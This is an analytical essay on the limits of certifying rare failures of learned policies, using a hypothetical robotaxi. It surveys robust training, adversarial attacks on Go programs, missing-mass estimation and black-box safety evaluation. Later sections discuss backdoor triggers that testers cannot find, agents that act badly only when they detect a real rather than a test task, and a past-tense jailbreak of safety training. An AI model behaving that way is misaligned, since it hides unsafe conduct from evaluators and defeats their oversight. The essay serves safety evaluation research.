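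Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses. At the level of disturbance reached in training, the certificate nearly matches the worst loss they could produce on test data, but this comparison leaves out εₙ. For handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98 per cent of the training images. That is enough to train a robust digit classifier, but exceptions on 2 per cent of the data are too many for a target of one in a million. All the methods they compared kept at least 99 per cent accuracy on undisturbed digits, but against large disturbances their method did worse than adversarial training methods that come with no certificate.

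Training on disturbed data can also overfit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that robustness on test data starts to decline partway through training. They attribute this to sampling error, and let the adversary change the probabilities as well, within a KL divergence of k, after it has moved the examples. The true average loss is then at most the worst-case training loss, except with probability at most

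exp(−kn) × (4/s)ᴺ,

where N is the number of balls of radius s needed to cover the space of possible inputs.

The method reduced overfitting in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the certificate is much less useful. N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They argue that this is manageable because real data occupy few dimensions, about 13 for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Yet if those digits filled a 13-dimensional cube, and the adversary could change each coordinate by a fifth of the cube's width, N would be 5¹³, or 1.2 billion. With k at 0.1, the bound would guarantee nothing with fewer than about 45 billion images, and MNIST has 60,000 for training. At that k, if a crash is possible anywhere, the certified crash rate also can't be lower than the 9.5 per cent derived in the last section.

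### Adding random noise to the agent's observations

Policy smoothing can certify bounded disturbances even when the network is not smooth. Before each decision, the software adds fresh random noise to the agent's observation, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the policy fails on a fraction q of trips with this noise and no other disturbance. An attacker or a faulty sensor then shifts the observations, and the squared sizes of all the shifts in a trip add up to at most r². The failure probability is then at most

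Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The policy receives only the noisy observations. A shift much smaller than σ barely changes their distribution, so it can't greatly change the probability of any outcome, whatever the network computes from them. The formula gives the highest probability that the shift can give to any outcome that had probability q before. It holds even if the attacker chooses each shift after seeing the effects of the earlier ones. Given the past, each shift changes the log-ratio of the probabilities with and without the shifts by a normally distributed amount, and the variances of these amounts add up to at most r²/σ².

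If q is one in a million, the bound is about 11 failures per million trips when r is half of σ, 87 when r equals σ and 2,950 when r is twice σ. To certify a failure rate of one in a million with r equal to σ, the service would need a failure rate under noise of about 4.4 per billion, which takes 685 million trips without a failure to establish. Smoothing therefore extends a measured failure rate to disturbed observations, but it requires more trials.

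The allowance r must also cover the whole trip. Over the 9,000 steps of a fifteen-minute trip, equal shifts can each be only about 1 per cent of σ if r equals σ. The guarantee does not cover a camera with a larger constant offset. Raising σ would allow larger shifts but make driving harder and increase q. The guarantee covers only false observations, so it does not apply to a real cyclist who appears where the tests had none.

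### Generating difficult objects for a robot to grasp

Small changes to pixels or coordinates are a poor model of how a robot's surroundings vary. For example, a robot that grasps household objects must handle mugs of different shapes, and slightly altering an image of one mug does not test this. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) therefore applies Sinha and colleagues' penalised search to a learned description of whole objects.

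The DRAGEN system uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each object into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the object from the list. A third network predicts from these numbers how badly the current policy will do. The system starts from known objects and changes their numbers to worsen the policy's predicted performance, with a penalty for moving far from the original values. It then rebuilds the altered objects, which might be mugs with narrower openings, and adds them to the training set. The policy trains on the larger set, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

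Ren and Majumdar tested three policies from each method, all trained in simulation, by trying each policy on 40 common objects with a real arm. Domain randomisation, one of the alternatives, trains on objects assembled at random from simple shapes. EGAD is an existing collection of objects of varied difficulty.

| Source of extra training objects | Successful grasps out of 40, by policy | Total out of 120 |
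|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 39, 39, 38 | 116 |
| EGAD | 37, 36, 36 | 109 |
| Domain randomisation | 36, 36, 36 | 108 |
| None | 34, 34, 33 | 101 |

Adversarial generation cut the failures from 19 to 4. Since all the policies faced the same 40 objects, this is weaker evidence than 120 independent attempts, but the ranking is clear. Every policy failed on one wooden cube because it was almost as wide as the gripper. For a policy with one failure in 40, the exact 95 per cent interval for the failure rate is 0.06 to 13 per cent.

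The theory behind the method bounds the worst predicted cost, which is informative about the true cost only if the prediction is accurate for objects the robot has not yet tried. Ren and Majumdar use predictions because a simulator does not supply the slopes that the search needs. They also force the predicted cost to change slowly from one object to the next, so it cannot represent a sudden failure such as the wooden cube. When they first trained the predictor on success or failure, the search did not produce varied, relevant shapes, so they switched to a graded cost, the lowest friction at which the grasp succeeded. A similar step for the taxi service would be to train the predictor on a measure such as the closest approach to another road user, instead of on whether a crash occurred.

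The size of the set also has to be tuned, because a larger set would give a stronger guarantee if training succeeded but can also make training fail. In a second task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright using images of a digit from the pendulum's camera. The reward, where 1 is best, was 0.84 at the chosen attack strength and 0.51 when the attack was two and a half times as strong. Training with no generated images scored 0.73.

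### Learning to be robust from a finite sample

All these methods look for a robust model within a fixed class, such as networks of one design. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, study whether that search, given enough data, succeeds for classifiers whenever such a model exists. Each input x has a set U(x) of disturbed versions. The robust error is the probability of drawing an x for which the classifier mislabels at least one version, so the worst case is taken over the versions of each input, not over the inputs themselves.

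The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning works whenever this number is finite, and the learner can choose the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. Montasser and colleagues prove that finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, for any choice of the sets U(x), but the learner may have to choose a classifier outside the class.

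Montasser and colleagues give a counterexample in which the class of classifiers has VC dimension 1. The correct label is "plus" for every input that matters, and each classifier in the class says "plus" except at a few points inside the sets of disturbed versions. The sample reveals which of these points matter near the inputs it contains, but not near other inputs. A learner restricted to the class must pick one of these classifiers and accept its errors. For any sample size, they can choose the class so that such a learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of a robust error above one in eight, even though some classifier in the class has no robust error.

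No two classifiers share a secret point, so a majority vote of any three has no flaws, but the vote is not in the class. The general proof also uses a vote, over classifiers trained on small parts of the sample. Finite VC dimension alone therefore does not guarantee that a single network trained to have no robust errors on the sample will be robust on new data.

The known sample sizes are large. If some classifier in the class has no robust error, the number of examples that guarantees a robust error below ε grows roughly as

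(d × d*) / ε,

apart from logarithms and a constant. Here d is the VC dimension and d* is a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, which is less than 2 to the power d + 1. For some classes d* is no larger than a multiple of d, as it is for classifiers that draw a straight boundary. In the worst case with d = 10, however, a target of one in a million calls for about half a trillion examples before the constant. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, 1/ε becomes 1/ε². These are upper limits, and better methods may need less. But Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower limit that grows as ln(1/δ)/ε, like the number of failure-free trials. The worst-case treatment removes the need to sample disturbances within each set, and leaves the cost of rare inputs as it was.

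The proof also assumes that the learner can find a classifier that is right on every disturbed version of its training examples, which takes a perfect search of each example's set of disturbed versions. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) treats learning with a perfect attack separately from learning with imperfect attack algorithms, which are the kind engineers have.

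### A known list of environments

Sometimes the developer can specify all the environments in advance but not their probabilities. Training for the lowest worst-case loss can then go wrong, because one hopeless environment, in which every policy fails, fixes the worst case whatever the policy does elsewhere. Regret avoids this by comparing a policy with the best available one in the same environment. If V(π, e) is the expected reward of policy π in environment e, its regret there is

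G(π, e) = (the highest V that any policy achieves in e) − V(π, e).

A minimax-regret policy makes its largest regret over a fixed set of environments as small as possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy is within ε of optimal under every distribution over those environments if and only if its largest regret is within ε of the minimum. The proof assumes that the policy can tell which environment it is in.

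A policy that can recognise its environment could in principle act optimally in each one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every environment, and therefore on average under any distribution over them. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal under every distribution must have a worst-case regret of at most ε, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the environment where the policy's regret is largest.

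Suppose a taxi approaches a hidden driveway, and the developer assigns these rewards:

| Action | Driveway empty | Cyclist riding out |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 0 (crash) |
| Slow down | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the taxi can detect the cyclist, the best policy drives past an empty driveway and slows down for a cyclist. Suppose cyclists appear on 1 training trip in 1,000. A policy that never slows down then earns an average reward 0.0009 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum could produce it. If the taxi later works in a district where cyclists appear on half the trips, the same policy earns 0.45 less than the best possible average.

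A policy whose largest regret is 0.001 performs within 0.001 of the best policy in either district. But its regret when a cyclist is present is 0.9 times the chance that it drives on, so it can still hit one cyclist in 900. Limiting this to one in a million would require a largest regret below 9 × 10⁻⁷. Even a near-optimal policy may be unsafe, because in an environment where no policy can avoid a crash, a policy that crashes every time has zero regret.

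The guarantee weakens further if the taxi can't detect the cyclist in time. Let p be the chance that it drives on instead of slowing down. Its regret is 0.1 × (1 − p) when the driveway is empty and 0.9p when a cyclist is coming. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.1, where both equal 0.09. So the minimax-regret policy drives into one hidden cyclist in ten. A taxi that always slowed down would hit none, but its largest regret would be 0.1, which is slightly worse by this criterion. Nobody would accept the policy that the criterion picks with these rewards. For the chance of driving on to fall to one in a million, a crash would have to score about −100,000.

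Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding a gap to ε. The gap is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve under the deployed distribution. If every deployed trip has a hidden cyclist, always slowing down earns 0.9 and has no regret. The minimax-regret policy earns 0.81, so its regret and the gap are both 0.09.

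### Mice that learn the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the theorem to goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their simulations, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so a mouse that heads for the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. The two behave differently only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

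The experiments varied the share of these informative mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the policies on informative mazes alone. Ordinary training, which drew mazes from the fixed mixture, produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes were informative. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. Two regret-based methods kept a store of mazes on which the current policy had high estimated regret and trained on those more often. In the corner game, both worked when 1 per cent of mazes were informative.

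The more capable method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to its stored mazes. When a separate algorithm calculated the best possible score in each maze, ACCEL succeeded in all three games, even with only 1 informative maze in 100,000. Small mazes are easy to solve exactly, but nobody can calculate the best possible score in a traffic scenario that way. When ACCEL had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the third game, in which the mouse collected keys and opened chests. High scores were rare in that game's informative mazes, so ACCEL underestimated regret there.

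In most combinations, when informative mazes became rarer than some threshold, the search found too few of them and the mouse learned the wrong goal. When the training mixture contained none, ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, but the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary maze into an informative one. These results are encouraging for the taxi service if engineers can build every relevant hazard into the simulator, even if they don't know how common each one is. A hazard that the simulator can't produce will not appear in training, however good the search is.

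### A search gives a lower bound

Every method in this section has to find the worst case, or something close to it. Let M be the true worst loss in the set and m the highest loss that a search has found. Finding a scenario with loss m proves that M is at least m, but a guarantee requires an upper bound on M. If m falls from 0.9 to 0.1 during training, either the policy has improved across the whole set or the search has stopped finding the bad scenarios, and we can't tell which from m alone.

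By the theorem on minimax regret, if the adversary's choice falls short of the true largest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Here η is the difference between the largest regret the search found and the largest that exists, so the search result alone does not show how large η is.

An upper limit requires proof that the search could not have missed anything. Sinha and colleagues can prove this because their penalised loss has a single peak. Another way is to check a fine grid of scenarios and prove that the loss can't change much between neighbouring points, but this works only for a few variables. Ten road users, each with a position along the road and a speed, give 20 variables. With ten values of each, there are 10²⁰ scenarios, and a computer that simulated a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

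Random search is faster but leaves parts of the set untested. If the policy crashes in one billionth of the set, a million random tries have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing every crash. Gradient-based search concentrates on promising areas and often does much better, but it can get stuck on a minor problem and miss a serious one elsewhere.

### Go programs that trained against their attackers

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of worst-case training. Players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by surrounding it. The rules define every possible scenario, the simulation is exact, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. So if a program trained to withstand attacks loses, the cause can't be an unrealistic simulator or a hazard outside the set.

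*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker is a learned agent trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. It won 97 per cent of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. People can learn the attack too, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against it.

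KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program reliably beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the defended versions. They also built their own defence by training the program and an attacker in turn for nine rounds.

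| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offers of two stones | 512 | 91 per cent |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a tenth attacker in the same series | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 per cent |

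Before May 2024, the developer had added positions from the two attacks on the December version to KataGo's training, but a further variant of the ring attack still won most of its games. The two-stone attack was of a new kind, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Training this attack took 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that program too.

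The nine-round defence beat the attackers used to train it. At 256 positions per move, each new version soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it was training on, and the final version beat all the earlier ones. The separately trained attacker still beat it, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into the defence. Without that test, its developers would have had good reason to think the defence robust.

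In the same experiment, the search for attacks sometimes got stuck. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did fairly badly against the program it was training to beat, so m fell, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. But M had not fallen, because the last attacker, which trained for longer, beat every version of the program, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three versions were no more robust than the last one, and that their attackers had stopped at poor strategies.

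More search by the defender helps. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the separately trained attacker's wins fall from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when the program examines 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. Attacks also require more computing. Training an attacker that won over 60 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 256 positions per move took 500 days on one graphics processor, and attacking it at 1,024 took slightly more than four times as much computing. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, it is plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. The 2024 results don't rule this out, since they come from a few defences of limited size.

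These win rates can't be used as crash rates for the taxi service, because the Go attackers played many games against a fixed copy of the program and learned from each one, whereas most road users are trying to avoid a collision. A policy could have a terrible worst case and still crash less than once in a million trips. Making attacks harder to find protects against people with limited resources, but dangerous scenarios arise in ordinary traffic without anyone searching for them, so a failure that is hard to find may still happen often enough for the service to miss its target.

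## Why can failures rarer than the tests not be estimated from data alone?

Suppose the taxi service's new policy completes 100,000 independent test trips without a serious crash. At least two policies could have produced this record. One never crashes. The other is a copy that drives in exactly the same way, except in some set of scenarios S, where it always crashes. If S has probability e under the tested distribution, the chance that n test trips all miss it is

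(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is one in a million, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 trips will not include the rare event. In that case, the two policies leave identical data, including the recordings, near-misses and braking patterns, so any analysis gives the same answer for both.

This limits every approval rule. Suppose the service approves a policy with probability a when its record is clean. It then approves the perfect policy with probability a and the crashing copy with probability at least 0.905a. To approve the crashing copy at most 5 per cent of the time, it would have to reject the perfect policy about 94 per cent of the time.

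The service can still use the rule of three to set an upper limit of 30 crashes per million trips, but it cannot tell where between 0 and 30 the true rate lies.

### The probability of what has not yet appeared

The service might try to estimate something easier, the probability that a trip is of a kind that never came up in the tests. This probability is called the missing mass. If the policy handles every trip of the kinds seen in the tests, and deployment follows the tested distribution, its crash rate can't exceed the missing mass. An earlier bound for shifted distributions used a similar number, the share m of deployed trips that are unfamiliar, but assumed it was known.

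The missing mass is the total probability of outcomes that do not appear in the data. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate it to a chosen relative accuracy, such as within 10 per cent of the truth, for every distribution. This holds even if the amount of data may depend on the distribution, because every estimator keeps failing on some distribution, however much data it receives.

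The proof repeats the two-world argument at smaller and smaller probabilities. Let half of all trips be of one kind. The other kinds come in pairs, with total probability 1/4 for the first pair, 1/8 for the next, and so on. Within each pair, one kind has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but it is unknown which kind has which share.

The fourteenth pair has a total probability of about 31 per million. Suppose 106,496 trips include every kind up to the first member of this pair and none beyond it. The missing mass is 53 per million if the absent member is the more common of the two, and 38 per million if it is the rarer. The data are the same in both cases, so the estimate is too, and it must be wrong by at least a sixth in one of them.

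Mossel and Ohannessian show that samples of this type occur with probability at least 1 in 5,000, and that the same bound holds for every later pair if the number of trips doubles each time. For each pair in order, they choose the split on which the estimator does badly. This produces a single distribution on which the estimator does badly repeatedly.

A failure chance of 1 in 5,000 is small, but they say they made no real effort to improve their constants. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter proof with a much larger chance of failure. It draws the distribution itself at random from a standard prior, the Dirichlet process. After n trips, the probability that the missing mass exceeds z is then (1 − z)ⁿ, whatever the trips contained. With 100,000 trips, the central 95 per cent range runs from 0.25 to 37 per million, whether the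 service has met ten kinds of trip or fifteen. Whatever estimate the service chose, the true value would differ from it by more than 10 per cent at least 78 per cent of the time.

Mossel and Ohannessian extend their result to continuous measurements. They show that no method can learn, for every distribution, the probability that the next measurement will exceed all previous ones. Fitting a tail shape to near-misses therefore also requires an assumption about the distribution.

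### What the Good–Turing estimate can do

These theorems rule out relative accuracy, but an estimate with a fixed margin of error is possible for every distribution. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the Enigma cipher. If N₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in n trips, their estimate of the missing mass is

G = N₁ / n.

If one trip is removed from the record at random, it is of a kind not found among the remaining trips only if that kind appeared exactly once, so the probability of removing such a trip is N₁/n.

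Suppose the service sorts its 100,000 trips into kinds, and 50 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then that 50/100,000, or 500 per million trips, would be of a kind not yet seen. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proves that the estimate's mean squared error for n trips is at most about 0.608/n, whatever the distribution. For 100,000 trips, this limits the root-mean-square error only to about 2,500 per million, five times the estimate.

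A certificate also needs a confidence level. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which uses the method to ask whether an optimisation program has met all the solution strategies it will need, gives a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) √[ln(3/δ) / n].

At 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 2.9 per cent (29,000 per million), which is 58 times the estimate. Reducing this term to one in a million would take about 85 trillion trips.

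Both margins are pessimistic for this example, because they have to cover the worst distribution. Skorski shows that the worst case is about 117,000 equally common kinds, of which some 43,000 would appear exactly once in 100,000 trips. Data with only 50 such kinds look nothing like that. Skorski also derives the error for a particular distribution, which is approximately

mean squared error ≈ [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)] / n,

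where N₁ and N₂ are the expected numbers of kinds that appear once and twice. With N₁ = 50 and N₂ = 25, the typical error is about 100 per million. So the estimate of 500 per million is probably quite good, although the service has to substitute the counts it observed for the expected ones, which it doesn't know.

The approximation leaves out a term of order 1/n², which corresponds to an error of order 1/n, or about ten per million here, so the method fails at the taxi service's target. If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but a kind with a probability of 30 per million would still have a 5 per cent chance of appearing in none of the 100,000 trips.

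### When the tail is heavy enough

*Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails* (Ohannessian and Dahleh, 2012) shows that relative accuracy is possible when the distribution is regularly varying. This means that the number of kinds with probability at least x grows like x^(−α) as x shrinks, for some α between 0 and 1, up to a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm. With α = 1/2, lowering x by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of kinds by about 10. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow such a law.

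Under this condition, the number of kinds that appear exactly once keeps growing, roughly as n^α. Chance fluctuations in this count become small relative to its size, and the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1. If each kind is instead half as likely as the one before, only about 1.4 kinds on average appear exactly once, however long the tests last. Sometimes none do, and the estimate is then zero even though the missing mass is always positive.

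Ohannessian and Dahleh estimate α by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of kinds seen. If the service's 100,000 trips contained 100 kinds, 50 of them seen once, α would be about 1/2. The missing mass then shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it from 500 per million to one per million would take about 25 billion trips. With a heavy tail, the missing mass stays large enough to estimate. Ayed and colleagues show that the estimate's relative error shrinks as n^(−α/2) for a power law and that no estimator can improve on this rate for all power laws. At α = 1/2, halving the relative error takes 16 times as many trips.

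Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that heavy tails are "both necessary and sufficient" for estimating rare probabilities. This seems slightly too strong, since they also prove that relative accuracy is possible if each kind is known to be a fixed fraction as likely as the one before. The fraction can then be estimated from the common kinds, and it determines the whole tail. The estimator in their main proof failed because each pair could be split either way, and any assumption that removes this freedom would be enough.

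Regular variation has two weaknesses for the taxi service. First, it describes the limit of ever rarer kinds of trip, so no finite test can confirm it, and the number of trips needed before the estimate becomes reliable depends on the unknown distribution. Second, it describes how often new kinds appear, not how the policy handles them. If we add one kind of trip with a probability of five in a million, on which the policy always crashes, and take that probability from the most common kind, the distribution is still regularly varying. If the test missed the new kind, the estimate of 500 per million is also still accurate to within a few per cent in the long run. But the crash rate has risen from zero to five in a million, which is five times the target.

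### What counts as a kind?

All these estimates also depend on how the service divides trips into kinds. If it uses only weather and time of day, every kind will appear many times and the estimated missing mass will be zero, but a kind such as "dry, daytime" will include both trips the policy handles and trips on which it crashes. If it records the exact position of every road user, no two trips will match, and the estimate will be 100 per cent.

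Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh measured this effect in data from wearable motion sensors in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026). Their blind-spot mass is the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, so a threshold of one gives the missing mass. They first sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from two people into 14 activities. Adding sensor tilt raised the number of kinds to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. Each refinement increased the blind-spot mass. With still finer categories, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples.

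They found almost the same figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions and present the agreement as evidence that the method is general. The agreement more likely reflects small samples divided into many categories. The measure is still useful for deciding where to collect more data, because it identifies which activities or diagnoses contribute most to it. But a safety argument based on it requires the model to behave consistently within each category, and counting examples can't establish that.

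*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) shows how distances can replace categories. It extends the Good–Turing estimate to the probability that a new case lies further than a chosen distance from every case in the sample. This avoids arbitrary boundaries between kinds of case, but the service would have to know how close a trip must be to a safe one to be guaranteed safe too.

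### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in deployment

The two-world argument has so far assumed that tests and deployment share one distribution, and it becomes much more damaging when their distributions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. It gives the example that rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense can bypass a model's safety training. A test set could contain almost no requests phrased this way, although any user can type one.

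Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines what this means for testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper compares a safe and an unsafe model that behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs. Triggers have probability e in the tests and a higher probability d in deployment. They raise the expected loss by L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

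A passive tester draws n inputs at random from the tested distribution. Whatever the tester's method of estimating the deployed risk, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(dL/4)(1 − e)ⁿ.

The two-world argument gives the factor (1 − e)ⁿ, and the size of the error also depends on d, the rate at which users meet the triggers. Suppose snow falls on one test trip in a million, and the taxi service then opens in a city where it falls on one trip in 100. If the unsafe policy always crashes in snow, its deployed crash rate is 10,000 per million trips. After 100,000 test trips, the expected error in the estimated crash rate is still at least 2,260 per million trips for one of the two policies.

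An adaptive tester chooses each input in the light of earlier answers and need not use the tested distribution at all. Srivastava's lower bound for this tester is

(eL/4)(1 − ne).

In the same example this is about 0.2 crashes per million, which is 10,000 times smaller and below the taxi service's target. The proof scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so every input the tester might pick has the same chance e of being a trigger. As Srivastava explains, users would then also meet triggers at an average rate of e, so the construction can't make triggers common in deployment. An adaptive tester who thought of snow would ask for tests in snow.

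For adaptive testers, the large gap between tests and deployment therefore depends on cryptographic assumptions that are standard but unproven. Under these assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger the bad behaviour on every deployed input, while a tester with limited computing power and no key would have almost no chance of finding even one input that triggers it.

Srivastava argues that access to a model's internals avoids these limits. A probe reads the network's internal activity and reports whether the trigger condition is active. Let γ be the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, so that a perfect probe has γ = 1. The paper's theorem puts the number of samples needed to estimate the deployed risk to within t, with failure probability η, at

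18 ln(12/η) / (γ²t²).

The trigger's rate in the tests doesn't appear in this formula. But the method needs samples from deployment, which the black-box testers did not have, and a service with such samples could count crashes directly. For a margin of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 99 trillion samples even with a perfect probe, while a direct test requires 3.0 million crash-free trips.

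The proof also contains an error. The step that corrects the estimated losses for the probe's mistakes leaves out how often the probe gives each answer. Suppose triggers make up 1 per cent of deployed trips, the policy crashes on all of them and on no others, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time both on trips with triggers and on trips without them. The paper's formula then estimates the loss on triggers as 0.09, when the true loss is 1, and gives a negative overall crash rate. The formula would be easy to correct, but measuring the probe's sensitivity would still require examples of the trigger.

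A network's internals may be more valuable as evidence about situations the tests did not sample. If engineers find the part of a network that recognises snow and see that it also suppresses braking, they have learned about snowy trips without sampling any. Srivastava's theorem does not cover this kind of evidence, whose value depends on how completely the engineers understand the network.

### Which assumptions would let real agents escape?

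These are worst-case results, and Srivastava accepts that they don't show hidden triggers in typical trained models. Ordinary training is unlikely to scatter failures at random, as a hash function would. When Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones, the failures shared an obvious feature, and a tester who staged such zones could probably have found the fault in far fewer trips than random sampling would take. But to base a certificate on such a pattern, the service must say which property its policy has and find evidence for it.

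One possible assumption is that every failure depends on only a few conditions. Suppose the service can describe trips by 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or a parked van, and assumes that at most three of them together determine whether the policy crashes. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and eight settings for each choice, so the service could stage every combination in at most 9,120 trips. If each of three conditions independently occurs on 1 trip in 100, all three coincide on one trip in a million, and random testing would need 3.0 million trips for a 95 per cent chance of including that combination at least once.

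This large saving depends on strong assumptions. If a dangerous combination caused a crash only 1 per cent of the time, the service would have to stage it about 300 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a crash. Engineers could check the limit of three conditions against past failures by counting how many conditions each one needed. But failures that need six conditions would usually be rarer, so they could be missing from the record even if they mattered. The list of 20 conditions might also omit an important one.

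A second candidate is that the agent is too simple to hide much behaviour. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. If computing power is unlimited, the VC dimension of the class of functions essentially determines whether the defender can win. This result would favour small, simple controllers. The paper also shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence exists for general programs of practical size. Decision trees are an intermediate case, in which defence is easier than learning the function. Engineers can check an agent's size and structure directly, but the networks that drive cars or run language-model agents are far from simple.

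A limit on the density ratio between deployment and the tests would also help, because triggers that are rare in the tests could not then be common in deployment. The service can sometimes ensure such a limit by how it designs its tests, as the mixture of ten cities showed, but the limit would have to hold for every feature the policy might respond to.

That last requirement is hardest to meet for language-model agents, because the trigger could be any sign that the task is real. Such signs might be rare in tests but present in nearly every deployed task. Developers can train a classifier to tell test tasks from real ones. If it succeeds, the agent could probably learn to do the same, and even if it fails, a more capable agent might notice something the classifier missed. Replaying recorded user tasks as tests removes many of the differences between test and real tasks, at least for tasks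 that don't depend on a live website or another person's replies.

Developers sometimes appeal to experience with similar agents, but the number of agents then matters more than the number of trips. Suppose the failures of 50 earlier policies all depended on at most three conditions. Even if the new policy is a random draw from the same population, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per cent on the share of such policies that could have failures depending on more than three conditions. A policy with a new architecture or training method may not belong to that population.

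Engineers can check an assumption more easily when they have built it into the system. For example, a separate program can limit the taxi's speed beside parked vans, whatever speed the learned policy outputs. If the program is short, engineers can verify it line by line, but they would still have to test whether the sensors detect the vans.

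## Can simulation measure rare failures with fewer trials?

A tester can stage dangerous situations in simulation instead of waiting for them, but the number of staged crashes doesn't show how often the policy would crash on ordinary trips. The tester can estimate that rate from the simulated results if they know how much more often they staged each scenario than it would occur under the tested distribution.

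Without staging, the cost is high. Suppose the service simulates n independent trips from the tested distribution and divides the number of serious crashes by n. If the true crash probability is p, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√[(1 − p) / (np)] ≈ 1/√(np).

When p is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 million runs, which contain about 100 crashes. The zero-failure test needs only 3.0 million trips because it sets an upper limit on p instead of estimating it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, 100 million fifteen-minute trips would take about 95 processor-years. Simulations of a policy that drives from camera images ran about 15 times slower.

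### Counting a staged crash as a fraction of a crash

Importance sampling draws trips from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which crashes are more common. Let Q(x) be the probability of scenario x under the tested distribution, R(x) its probability under the proposal, and A the set of crash scenarios. Then

p = Σ Q(x) = Σ R(x) × [Q(x)/R(x)],

where both sums run over A. The service therefore draws n trips from R, gives each crash the weight Q(x)/R(x), gives every other trip a zero, and takes the average. A crash that the proposal makes 1,000 times as common counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is right on average provided that R gives some probability to every possible crash. Its variance is

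(1/n) × [Σ Q(x)²/R(x) − p²],

again with the sum over A. Because R(x) is in the denominator, a crash scenario that the proposal makes too rare can add an enormous term.

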